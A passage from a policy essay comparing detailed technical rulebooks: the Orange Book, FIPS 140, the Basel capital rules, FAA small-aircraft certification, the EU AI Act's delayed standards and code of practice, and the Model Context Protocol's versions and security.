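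Even detailed criteria left room for dispute about what they meant. An early draft named IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, as an example of a C2 product. In 1984 the evaluators gave it the lower C1 rating, apparently because it did not guarantee that a new file would be free of data from deleted ones. Makers and evaluators then argued for years over phrases such as "named objects", in an online forum that grew to more than 2,500 entries. Evaluators also began to demand design documents from C2 applicants that went well beyond what the text required, and makers hired people to write documents that no engineer used. In practice, makers had to satisfy the evaluators' interpretation of the text, which they could learn only by applying.

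The classes also became outdated as technology changed. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that they addressed standalone computers, and by the 1990s most computers were joining networks.

### What a patch does to a certificate

An evaluation examines one version of a product in one configuration. *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World* (Schneier, 2001) gives the example of Windows NT, whose C2 rating held only for a specific configuration. A contributor to NANOG, a mailing list for network engineers, recalled that adding memory or a disk technically voided an Orange Book rating. He called the paperwork for carrying a rating over to new software a "true horrorshow".

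Suppose certifying version 1.0 of a firewall takes twelve months and the maker issues a security patch every month. When the certificate arrives, it covers software that is twelve patches old. A buyer who must use certified products can run version 1.0, with flaws that attackers have had up to a year to study, or version 1.12, which nobody has certified. Faster evaluation narrows the gap but cannot close it while the maker keeps patching.

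The Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced the Orange Book and its European counterpart in 1999. Manufacturers no longer needed separate evaluations in America and Europe, and by Lipner's count 17 countries carried out evaluations and nine more accepted the results. But the scheme still required heavy documentation, and independent researchers were soon finding as many security flaws in evaluated products as in others. In 2014, after three decades of detailed evaluation, the American branch of the scheme concluded that broad evaluation of operating systems did not justify its cost, and restricted itself to testing specific features.

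FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules, limits the patching problem by covering only the hardware or software that does a product's encryption. A maker can change the rest of the product without changing the certified module. Federal agencies that use encryption must use validated modules, and NIST regards data encrypted any other way as unprotected. The patching problem remains for changes to the module itself. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, a guide from a company that sells related software, tells buyers to match the certificate to the exact version they run, not just the product family. In NIST's *Modules In Process List*, two successive releases of Check Point's firewall system, R82.10 and R82.20, have separate entries covering the same models.

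The wait has two stages. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and government reviewers then check the laboratory's report. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026) lists 233 modules at the laboratory stage in June 2026, including a storage adapter that had been there since August 2024. On 30 November, 181 modules were with the reviewers. One set of Oracle network devices entered laboratory testing on 7 April 2026 and reached government review on 16 November, more than seven months later.

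Thirteen modules were waiting for a review to start, and one of them had waited since August 2025. Applicants may have caused some of that delay, because the laboratory must pay a fee before a review can begin. Five entries were for Ubuntu 22.04, a version of Linux released in April 2022. They may be updates to modules that already have certificates, but the reviewers were still working on software more than four years old.

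The standard also changes slowly. NIST issued FIPS 140-2 in 2001 and its successor, FIPS 140-3, in 2019. It stopped accepting most applications under the older version by April 2022, and scheduled the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to a "historical" list after 21 September 2026. All 172 modules that NIST names in its November queue were submitted under the new version. Allison's *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* explains that modules on the historical list keep running, but that agencies "should not include" them in new purchases. A maker without a new certificate will therefore find it harder to sell to agencies, even though its code has not changed.

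### Bank capital: from 30 pages to more than 600

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders and absorbs losses first. A bank with assets of 100 and debts of 96 has capital of 4, so a loss of 5 makes it insolvent. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets, which gives 4 percent. A risk-weighted ratio first multiplies each asset by a weight for its supposed risk. If the bank holds 50 in government bonds with a weight of zero and 50 in mortgages with a weight of 50 percent, its risk-weighted assets are 25 and its ratio is 16 percent. The bank then looks very safe by its risk-weighted ratio, even though it looks fragile by its leverage ratio.

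The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors, agreed the first international capital rules in 1988. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a Bank of England speech, traces their growth. Basel I was 30 pages long and had five risk weights, which a supervisor could apply with pen and paper. Banks learned to exploit these coarse weights. In 1996 the committee let banks use their own statistical models for trading risks, and in 2004 Basel II, which was 347 pages long, let them do the same for loans. Basel III, written after the financial crisis, brought the total to more than 600 pages.

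In "The Dog and the Frisbee", the dog catches the frisbee without calculating its flight, by running so that its angle of gaze stays constant. Haldane and Madouros argue that simple rules can also be more accurate than complex ones when the future is uncertain, because a model with many parameters and little data fits noise as if it were pattern. They cite a study in which dividing money equally among the available assets beat a mathematically optimal portfolio unless the investor had about 250 years of data.

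*Taking uncertainty seriously* (2014), a Bank of England paper by Aikman and colleagues, tested this on a simulated portfolio of company loans, using default records from 1920 to 2011. Basel II let banks estimate default rates from as little as five years of experience, and set its formula so that losses should exceed capital once in a thousand years. In the simulation, losses exceeded capital about ten times as often. Several years with few defaults lowered the estimates, which lowered the required capital just before defaults rose again. Under the fixed weights of Basel I and of Basel II's simpler option, losses never exceeded capital, though these weights required about 50% more capital. When Aikman and colleagues scaled down the weights in the simpler option to require the same capital as the formula, it still did better.

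For the riskiest loans, by contrast, the models did better than the fixed weights but required two to three times as much capital. Aikman and colleagues also found two simple fixes for the models: using about 20 years of data, or setting a floor on estimated default rates. With such floors, the models did very well and usually required less capital than the fixed weights. The simulation assumes that banks do not react to the rules, which favors all the approaches.

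The same paper then examined real failures, using a sample of nearly every bank outside China that had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. Of these 116 banks in 25 countries, 42 failed between 2007 and 2009. Governments rescued many banks before they could default, so classifying a bank as failed rests partly on judgement, for example about how much state support counts. Aikman and colleagues wrote in the 2021 journal version that simple indicators, including the leverage ratio, often predicted failure better than complex ones. Haldane and Madouros had reported preliminary results in 2012 that also favoured the leverage ratio over the risk-weighted ratio.

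In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang studied 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found the same for large banks, but for smaller banks both ratios helped predict failure. The difference matters because large banks had the most scope to use their own models and rearrange their assets.

Kaplow's argument favours detailed rules where people apply them often, and banks apply risk weights to millions of loans. The Basel results suggest that drafters also need enough evidence to get the details right, and severe banking crises are too rare to provide it.

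The usual objection to a simple capital ratio is that banks can game it. A bank that must hold capital worth 4% of its assets, whatever they are, can raise its profits by replacing government bonds with speculative loans. *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability*, by Grill, Lang and Smith, found in a large sample of EU banks that those bound by the ratio did take slightly more risk, but their extra capital more than offset it.

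A harder objection is that the leverage ratio could lose its predictive power once banks have to meet it. Supervisors in most countries were not enforcing one before the crisis, but banks were arranging their assets to satisfy the risk-weighted ratio, which probably made that ratio a worse guide to their health. American banks did face a simple leverage requirement before 2008, but it covered only assets on their balance sheets, so they could meet it by moving exposures elsewhere. Several of the largest still needed rescue.

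Basel III uses both a risk-weighted ratio, which requires more capital against riskier assets, and a leverage ratio, which limits how large a bank can grow on a given amount of capital. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021), at the Bank of England, justify using both on the principle that each policy goal needs its own tool.

Excluding buffers, a bank must hold high-quality capital equal to at least 6 percent of its risk-weighted assets and 3 percent of its total exposure (the leverage ratio). The two minimums are equal when the average risk weight is 50 percent. Below that average, the leverage ratio requires more capital, so a bank gains nothing more by persuading its supervisor that its assets are safe. Above it, the risk-weighted ratio requires more, so a bank that makes riskier loans must hold more capital. Each rule closes a loophole in the other, which more careful drafting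 of either rule alone could not do.

### Small aircraft: goals in the law, details elsewhere

Before anyone can manufacture an aircraft for use in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve its design. Scheduled flying has become extremely safe under this detailed certification, though pilot training, air traffic control and the investigation of every serious accident deserve much of the credit. But the FAA also approved the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down before two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

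The balance looked worse for small aeroplanes. *Understanding Part 23 rewrite*, from the American pilots' and aircraft owners' association AOPA, explains that the rules assumed designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Makers using newer technology often had to negotiate a special condition or an exemption. Two studies for the FAA, in 2009 and 2013, warned that this process was keeping out equipment that could make flying safer, and Congress ordered a rewrite in 2013.

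The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) took effect on 30 August 2017. It covers aeroplanes with up to 19 passengers and a take-off weight of up to 19,000 pounds. It raises the required level of safety for icing and for loss of control, the most common cause of fatal accidents in small aircraft, and otherwise keeps it the same. Its main change is to specify the results a design must achieve instead of the design itself. For example, 32 rules on instruments and equipment became one, which requires markings to be conspicuous and to make each instrument's function clear, according to *Aviation Certification* (2020), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

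The detail remains, because an applicant must still show how its design meets each goal, by a method that the FAA accepts. The applicant can follow standards from ASTM International, whose committee includes manufacturers and regulators from several countries. It can also use the old rules, except for icing, loss of control and novel designs, or propose its own method. The hope was that a committee could update its standards faster than a government can amend regulations.

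The committee did so, but the FAA fell behind. It accepted the first ASTM standards in May 2018, almost nine months after the law took effect. It then neither accepted nor rejected any until September 2020, while ASTM published four updates, partly because the FAA had moved the person who coordinated the reviews to other work. One applicant waited two years for approval of its method, and staff at one FAA office said another applicant had to produce ten times as many documents as the old rules would have required. By July 2020 the agency had approved eleven modifications to existing aircraft under the new rules, but no new aeroplane.

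FAA engineers told GAO that they were unsure how much evidence to ask for. Some also checked designs against the old rules in case the general wording missed something. Companies that modify aircraft also had difficulty, because a method the original maker had devised could be a trade secret.

In March 2022, Textron's Cessna SkyCourier, a twin-engine cargo and passenger aeroplane, became the first new design to pass. Gime and Lunds, flight-test engineers at Textron, describe the work in *Showing Compliance in an Amendment 64 World*. The certification plan alone took just over 18 months to write. ASTM holds copyright in its standards, so Textron needed permission to quote them, and suppliers and FAA staff needed their own subscriptions to read them. For stalls, the FAA accepted one edition of a standard in its notice and withheld general acceptance from a later one, but encouraged applicants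 to propose the later one anyway. Gime and Lunds still think the new approach offers more flexibility. The FAA now publishes a summary of the methods used for each approved design, which should help companies that modify aircraft.

GAO has followed the rewrite since. By March 2025 the FAA reported that approval times had fallen and that it had issued no special conditions or exemptions for aircraft under the new rules. The fall in approval times is encouraging. The absence of exemptions is weaker evidence, because an applicant rarely needs an exemption from a rule that prescribes no design, and applicants now negotiate with the FAA over the method of compliance. Too few of these aircraft are flying for the FAA to measure their safety. In April 2026, more than eight years after the rules took effect, the FAA completed the last of the staff guidance that GAO had asked for.

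Entry is still expensive. In June 2026 AOPA, which wants cheaper aircraft for its members, wrote that certifying a new small aeroplane typically takes many years and tens of millions of dollars. It welcomed an alternative to this process. Under another reform, the FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC)*, makers of light-sport aircraft declare that their designs meet consensus standards instead of having the FAA certify each design. Those certification rules took effect on 24 July 2026, and AVweb's *FAA Accepts New MOSAIC Light-Sport Standards* reports that the FAA accepted the matching standards eight days earlier. The standards for the 2017 rules had come almost nine months late.

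### What the detail bought and what it cost

| Regime | Rules in time? | Revision | New uses without revision? | Harm in scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book | Yes, for standalone military computers | Replaced after 16 years | No, networks did not fit | Evaluated products did no better under attack |
| FIPS 140 | Yes | 18 years between the last two versions | Partly, since many products can share one module | No clear measure |
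| Basel capital rules | Yes, but too lenient at first | 1996, 2004 and after the 2008 crisis | Poorly, as new kinds of asset escaped the weights | Many large banks failed in 2007–09 |
| Small aircraft, before 2017 | Yes | 8 years from the first study to the new rules | Only by special condition or exemption | Acceptable overall, weak on loss of control |
| Small aircraft, since 2017 | The standards came 9 months late | By committee, then FAA acceptance | Yes, so far | Too few aircraft to tell |

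Detailed rules gave applicants more certainty than critics acknowledge. After the old text stopped being law, some FAA engineers went back to using it as a checklist, and other Textron projects still use it to show compliance. But the Orange Book gave makers much less certainty than its length implied, because evaluators kept adding to it.

Comparability depends less on the length of the rules than on who makes the choices within them. Under Basel I, two banks with identical loans had identical risk weights. Basel II was more than ten times as long, but it let banks use their own models, which could produce different weights for the same loans. A FIPS certificate covers less but allows a cleaner comparison, since every module at a given level has passed the same tests.

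The cost fell mainly on newcomers and on anyone who needed to change a product quickly. An established maker can spread the cost of a certificate over many sales, while a new one must pay it before its first sale. The penalty on patching is worse still, because patches keep software safe. Aircraft makers suffer less from it, since they change certified designs far less often than software companies change their code.

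Outside pressure started most of the revisions. Basel added the leverage ratio only after a financial crisis, and it took an act of Congress to get the aircraft rules rewritten. FIPS 140 relied on an expiry date, which forces makers to move to the new version even when nothing has gone wrong. The aircraft reform went furthest, moving the technical detail out of the regulation so that a committee could revise it. The EU AI Act divides the work in the same way. But the aircraft committee's updates had no official standing until the FAA accepted them, and for more than two years the agency lacked the staff to keep up.

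## The EU AI Act and its missing technical standards

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It has 113 articles, but on most technical questions it sets only a goal. A committee of outside experts was supposed to supply the details before the duties took effect. The committee did not finish in time, and the EU postponed the duties in July 2026.

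### What the law settles

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by their use. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. Makers of chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with AI, and makers of image generators must mark what their systems produce. The Act sets no requirements for most other systems. Nearly all of its detailed rules concern a fourth group, high-risk systems.

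The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first covers uses listed in Annex III, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* summarises as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The second is AI that serves as a safety component in products EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices.

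The company that puts a high-risk system on the market, called the provider, must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs, and make it possible for a person to oversee it. The provider must also document the system, assess its compliance, monitor it after it is sold, and have a quality management system.

The EU AI Act is a long rulebook, but its accuracy requirement is open-ended. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act doesn't settle how to measure accuracy or whether 90 percent is enough. EU product law usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal duty.

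The technical standards are voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow them must show in another way that it complies with the Act. The standards matter even more for biometric systems, because a provider may assess its own product only if it has applied them. Otherwise it must pay an outside body to do the assessment.

### From the request to the first standard

The Commission sent its request on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. It went to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI is JTC 21. The Act was more than a year from becoming law, so the committee began work from a text that lawmakers were still changing.

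The first deadline was April 2025. The Commission updated the request that June and extended the deadline to August, but the committee missed both dates, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes how the two organizations' boards responded in October. A small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in its public enquiry, when outsiders comment, could skip the formal vote that normally follows. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned the measures could undermine consensus.

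The first standard, EN 18286, was adopted on 12 July 2026 and cited in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it with the words "This standard changes everything", which overstates its scope. It is a quality management standard that covers how a company organises its governance, documentation and control of a system over its life, and it does not set how accurate the applicant-ranking software must be.

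By July the committee had published 18 documents and had 35 more in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. Few of the 18 help a company comply with the Act. They include background reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists. In October, EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard for the Act.

The table shows the main drafts. The forecasts come from iTeh Standards, which sells standards and listed them in June 2026 in its entries *AI Risk Management*, *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*. The earlier plans come from ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which a European trade union body helps to produce.

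| Subject | Public enquiry | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Closed 22 January 2026 | July 2026, cited in October |
| Cybersecurity | From 7 May 2026 | Forecast for 12 January 2027 |
| Risk management | From 7 May 2026 | Forecast for 30 March 2027 |
| Logging | Planned for 23 January 2026, began 28 May | Forecast for 30 May 2027 |
| Transparency and human oversight | Planned for 23 January 2026 with logging, now separate drafts | In development |
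| Conformity assessment | Planned for February 2026 | In development |
| Bias, and quality of datasets | Working drafts planned for early 2026 | In development |

The drafts also depend on one another, which creates further work. The risk management draft of May 2026 refers readers to a single standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, but the logging draft that went out three weeks later covers only logging. The committee can correct this before publication, and it had already set up a forum to look for such inconsistencies.

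### Why the committee was late

One reason is the committee's size. ETUC reports that about 200 people from 22 European countries, including representatives of consumers, trade unions and small firms, registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, calls it one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. The committee works by consensus, and its members had to handle more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the risk management draft alone. They meant to finish that draft by mid-December 2025, but the enquiry did not open until the following May.

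The Commission blamed a shortage of technical expertise for the delay. Its own reviews also added work, though this was probably worthwhile. The Commission found that the cybersecurity draft would not qualify as a harmonised standard, so the drafters rewrote it. The Commission now checks every requested standard before the public enquiry instead of waiting until the end.

Smith's other reason is that the Commission asked for standards in areas with no established state of the art. As a result, the 71-page risk management draft requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable but does not specify any acceptable level. No single level could work, because the document has to cover both exam-marking software and power-grid controls. But this leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the most disputed question.

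JTC 21 was not slow compared with other standards bodies. EN 18286 took 1,147 days from the Commission's request to adoption, about as long as the median IETF document of 2020 took from its first draft. The Commission had allowed about 700 days for the whole set of standards. Earlier European experience should have made the Commission more cautious. Smith notes that one cement standard has been under revision for over a decade, and that makers of radio equipment waited until 2025 for harmonised standards on some security duties. Until then, nearly all of them had to plan for an expensive outside assessment.

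Commercial conflict may also have slowed the work, as Simcoe found it did at the IETF, but outsiders can't easily tell because confidentiality rules cover the drafts. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the public cannot see the committee's agendas, minutes or membership. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman called these significant issues, since harmonised standards form part of EU law, and asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to improve transparency. Reading a draft can also be expensive. Germany's standards body offered the risk management text for comment that autumn at prices from €173.40, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

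### Why the new dates are fixed

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, explains that the Commission wanted their start to depend on the readiness of standards or other support. Duties for the listed uses would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that these were available, and duties for AI in products after twelve months. If the standards never came, the duties would still have begun on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

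Business groups disagreed about how to set the delay. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the new deadlines tied to the standards. Two telecom associations wanted a full year after the standards were in place. The technology association CCIA Europe asked for fixed dates, and lawmakers chose the dates it had named. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the duties for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

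In the recitals, the introductory paragraphs explaining their reasons, lawmakers cited late standards and guidance, the slow appointment of national authorities and the need for legal certainty. Under the Commission's version, a company might have learned its deadline only six months ahead, based on a disputable judgement about readiness. A floating date would also have let firms with seats on the committee gain time by prolonging the drafting.

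But the fixed dates are the latest ones the Commission had proposed. Lawmakers gave up the chance of an earlier start and got only predictability in return. The duties will begin on those dates whether or not the standards exist.

The Commission took 94 days to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. If the logging standard comes out on its forecast date and the Commission takes as long to cite it, the citation will come around 1 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for the listed uses. The telecom associations had asked for twelve months.

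Under the regulation, a provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This spares firms from rebuilding products already in use, but it also gives them a reason to put off improvements, much as security certificates discouraged patches.

Niestadt reports that the consumer organisation BEUC criticised the postponement, while campaigners, trade unions and others had warned against reopening the Act at all. The EU's data protection authorities accepted the general aim of easing implementation, but opposed the plan to stop registering systems that providers had themselves judged not to be high-risk, since a public register lets others check those judgements. They also opposed weakening the duty to train staff to use AI, and wanted strict limits on using sensitive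 personal data to correct bias.

Industry groups replied that they needed the changes to stay competitive and could not comply without the missing tools. The Commission conceded that several compliance costs could be higher than it first estimated, and said the new timetable would save between €68 million and €204 million. It did no separate impact assessment, saying the amendments were technical.

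The critics won some of these points, but the postponement stayed. Registration survived with simpler forms, and companies must still support AI literacy among their staff, though they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level. Raposo (2026), who by contrast considers the Act overregulation, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. White & Case likewise tells its clients that the extension does not materially reduce the work.

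### The code of practice

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, have separate duties under the Act. Every provider must document its model and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies mainly by the computing power used to train them, must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these duties and instead pointed companies to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

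Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and nearly a thousand people took part. Work began in September 2024 and went through three drafts before publication on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline and about three weeks before the duties began.

The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter supplies a standard form for describing a model. The copyright chapter commits signatories to obey robots.txt when they crawl the web, which gives that voluntary signal some backing in law. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. Their developers promise to document how they manage risk, to test models before release and to report serious incidents. They must all consider the dangers of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Each company still chooses how much risk to accept, as in the risk management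 draft.

By August 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Providers that refuse to sign a code still have to meet the duties. Signing protects them less than following a harmonised standard would. They may rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate, but it gives them no presumption of compliance. The 2026 regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve codes by a formal legal act.

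The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began. The European AI Board, made up of member state representatives, discussed enforcement priorities and recent incidents on 17 September. In *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, Brinsa (2026) writes that the agenda looks like that of a regulator with active cases, but an agenda is weak evidence that those cases exist. The amendment also gave the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of most AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the maker of the underlying model.

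### How the Act can change

The Commission can update parts of the Act without a new law. It can add uses to the high-risk list, within areas the Act already names, through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council of member governments objects. The 2026 regulation gave it a similar power to drop duties that overlap with product law, with a deadline of August 2027. Where standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can write substitutes called common specifications, which carry the same presumption. Lawmakers listed common specifications among the things that were late, even though the power to write them seems meant for this situation.

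The list of banned practices is harder to change. The Commission must review it regularly, but only Parliament and the Council can add to it. In 2026 they banned systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without consent. The ban was not among the main points of the Commission's proposal, and lawmakers added it during negotiations. The bill became law eight months after it was proposed, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. A legislature can evidently move quickly when a bill is already under way and few people want to defend the practice.

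### Judging the two instruments

The high-risk rules have so far failed to arrive in time. Their duties will first apply more than six and a half years after the Commission's proposal. The code did better because it was ready just before the duties it explains took effect, though ChatGPT had by then been public for more than two and a half years. The code was also easier to produce, since only a few dozen companies needed it and it did not have to follow a standards body's procedures or be cited in the Official Journal.

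Both instruments have proved somewhat adaptable, but in 2026 the EU mostly revised the timetable. The experts who wrote the code could revise it much faster than Parliament can amend a law. It is unknown whether companies would sign a stricter version, and they can leave a voluntary code far more easily than they can avoid a statute.

Because the Act classifies systems by purpose, it covers hiring software built on any technique, including those invented after 2021. But this scheme had no natural place for a model that can serve almost any purpose, so lawmakers had to add a chapter on general-purpose models before the Act was finished. The code of practice mostly sets out what a company must do and report, and it leaves much of the testing method open, which allows for new methods.

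It is too early to judge whether either instrument has reduced harm. Fines for general-purpose models have been possible for only four months, and companies may take safety measures that they would have taken anyway. The duties for high-risk systems will have no effect to measure before December 2027. Even after that, the exemption for unchanged older products will make it harder to compare systems that follow the rules with systems that don't.

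## AI agents: standards for connection and standards for conduct

While the EU's committee was drafting standards for high-risk AI, a few companies wrote connection standards for AI agents and brought them into wide use within months. The most important, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), specifies how an agent connects to a tool but sets almost no rules for conduct, meaning what the agent then does with the tool.

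### How MCP connects an agent to a tool

Without a shared format, every AI application needs its own connector for each service it uses, so connecting ten applications to 100 services would take 1,000 connectors. With a shared format, each application and each service needs only one, for a total of 110.

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 for this purpose. The application that the user sees, such as a chat assistant or a coding program, is the host. Inside it, a component called the client handles the connection. At the other end is a server, a small program that offers tools such as searching a calendar or sending an email. Suppose a user asks an assistant to move a meeting:

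1. The user connects the assistant to a calendar server. If the server guards a private account, the user logs in and approves the connection, and the client receives a token, a string of characters that it attaches to later requests.
2. The client requests the server's list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs that the tool needs.
3. The host passes the list to the AI model, which picks a tool and fills in the inputs.
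4. The client sends this call to the server, which checks the token and does the work.
5. The server returns the result, and the host hands it to the model. If the server needs a missing detail or a confirmation, it returns a request for that instead, and the client repeats the call with the user's answer.

An MCP tool call is short. In a sample from the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, the essential part is the tool's name, `search_docs`, and one input, the search terms. Most of the rest gives the protocol version and identifies the client. A call that transfers money has the same form as one that reads a file.

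The Model Context Protocol includes principles of conduct. For example, hosts must get the user's explicit consent before running any tool, and users should understand what a tool does before they approve it. But the protocol's maintainers concede that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". A server can also label its tools, for instance as read-only or destructive. In one of the protocol's *21 posts tagged mcp*, the maintainers call these labels hints and tell hosts not to rely on them unless they trust the server. That advice is sensible, given how many websites sent invalid P3P codes to a browser that did not check them.

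### Five versions in 21 months

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces how the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) added authorisation in stages. The maintainers built it on OAuth, the web's usual system for letting one service act on a user's account at another without learning the password. The protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the changes in the latest version.

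| Version | Days since the one before | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | – | First release, with no required authentication |
| 26 March 2025 | 141 | OAuth for web-based servers that want authorisation; advice to let clients register automatically |
| 18 June 2025 | 84 | Servers must accept only tokens meant for them |
| 25 November 2025 | 160 | Preference for a new registration method, with the old one as a fallback |
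| 28 July 2026 | 245 | End of the opening handshake and of sessions; deprecation of the old registration method |

The average gap between MCP revisions is 158 days, while the median IETF document of 2020 took 1,170 days from its first draft. The comparison somewhat favors MCP, because its maintainers were revising their own text, while the IETF has to get rival companies to agree.

The July 2026 version of MCP is the most interesting because it guarantees less than earlier versions. Previously, a client and server began with a handshake to establish which version and features each supported, and the server could issue a session ID for the client to include in every later request. If it did, a service running on many machines had to send each user back to the machine that held the session, or share sessions among all the machines. Now each request includes the information the server needs,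 so any machine can answer it. A server that needs to keep data between requests, such as the contents of a shopping basket, gives the model an identifier to pass back as an ordinary input.

Dropping sessions is close to what Beck's hourglass theorem recommends. It weakened the specification, so more kinds of server can now support it, and applications that need memory can rebuild it on top. The maintainers also moved long-running tasks out of the core into an optional extension. Extensions carry some of the risk that options carried in OSI, because two products can both follow MCP and have no extension in common. Those products can still exchange plain tool calls, while two OSI networks built on different options could not exchange data without a converter.

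Developers whose programs relied on sessions had to rewrite those programs. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) report that official code libraries in four programming languages supported the new version on the day it came out, and they promise at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. The protocol has not yet become too rigid to change, since it could drop its opening handshake after less than two years. But the twelve-month promise is an early sign that changing it is getting harder, because the maintainers now have to protect the people who built on the last version.

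### How far MCP has spread

Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026, about 15 months after launch, and note that the internet took roughly two decades to reach as many connected computers. The count comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), which started with 73,338 entries, mostly from GitHub, where programmers share code. Stein removed duplicates, entries that nobody had marked as a favourite, and pages that were not servers or did not define their tools, which left 19,388. Zhou and colleagues looked instead for servers that answer over the internet and confirmed 7,973. The comparison with the early internet is also loose because an MCP server is only a small program, whereas a connected computer in the 1980s was an expensive machine.

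MCP has nonetheless spread fast. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of the official libraries a month, after a fourfold increase that year. Downloads count installations, many of them automatic, so they are a better guide to growth than to the number of users.

Developers have also found uses for the protocol without waiting for a revision. The 19,388 servers in Stein's study offer 177,436 tools, for anything from editing documents to sending cryptocurrency. Software development accounts for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of the downloads. Stein used an AI model to separate tools that only read or analyse information from those that act on the outside world, for example by changing a file or sending an email. Tools that act made up 27 percent of downloads in November 2024 and 65 percent in February 2026. Human checkers agreed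 with the model on 81 percent of a sample, so the exact shares are uncertain, but a rise of that size is probably real. Mistakes by agents therefore increasingly have consequences beyond a wrong answer.

### Why security is hard to add later

Like the early internet, MCP did not initially require authentication, and Bucknall and colleagues think agent protocols could suffer similar security problems as a result. The internet's first users were a small group of academics who trusted one another, and its designers gave security a low priority. In November 1988 a graduate student released a self-copying program, the Morris worm, that disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those connected. Engineers later developed secure versions of the main protocols, including HTTPS, DNSSEC and signed routes, but users were slow to adopt them.

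Bucknall and colleagues divide the obstacles into practical and economic ones. The practical obstacles are that somebody has to install new software without interrupting the service, and that the software must usually keep working with older, insecure versions, which attackers can then exploit. The economic obstacles are that each party pays for protection that may do little until others adopt it, and that people who already have a free, insecure version may refuse to pay for security they would otherwise have bought.

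Their best example from MCP itself is client registration. Before a user can approve an AI application's access to an account, the application has to register with the server's login system. Developers cannot register every application with every server by hand, so the March 2025 version recommended letting applications register themselves on first contact. Many server developers lacked the expertise to do this safely, so the November 2025 version preferred another method, in which the application publishes a description of itself that the login system can look up. The maintainers kept the old method so existing software would keep working. They deprecated it in July 2026, and under their own policy they cannot remove it before July 2027, more than two years after they introduced it.

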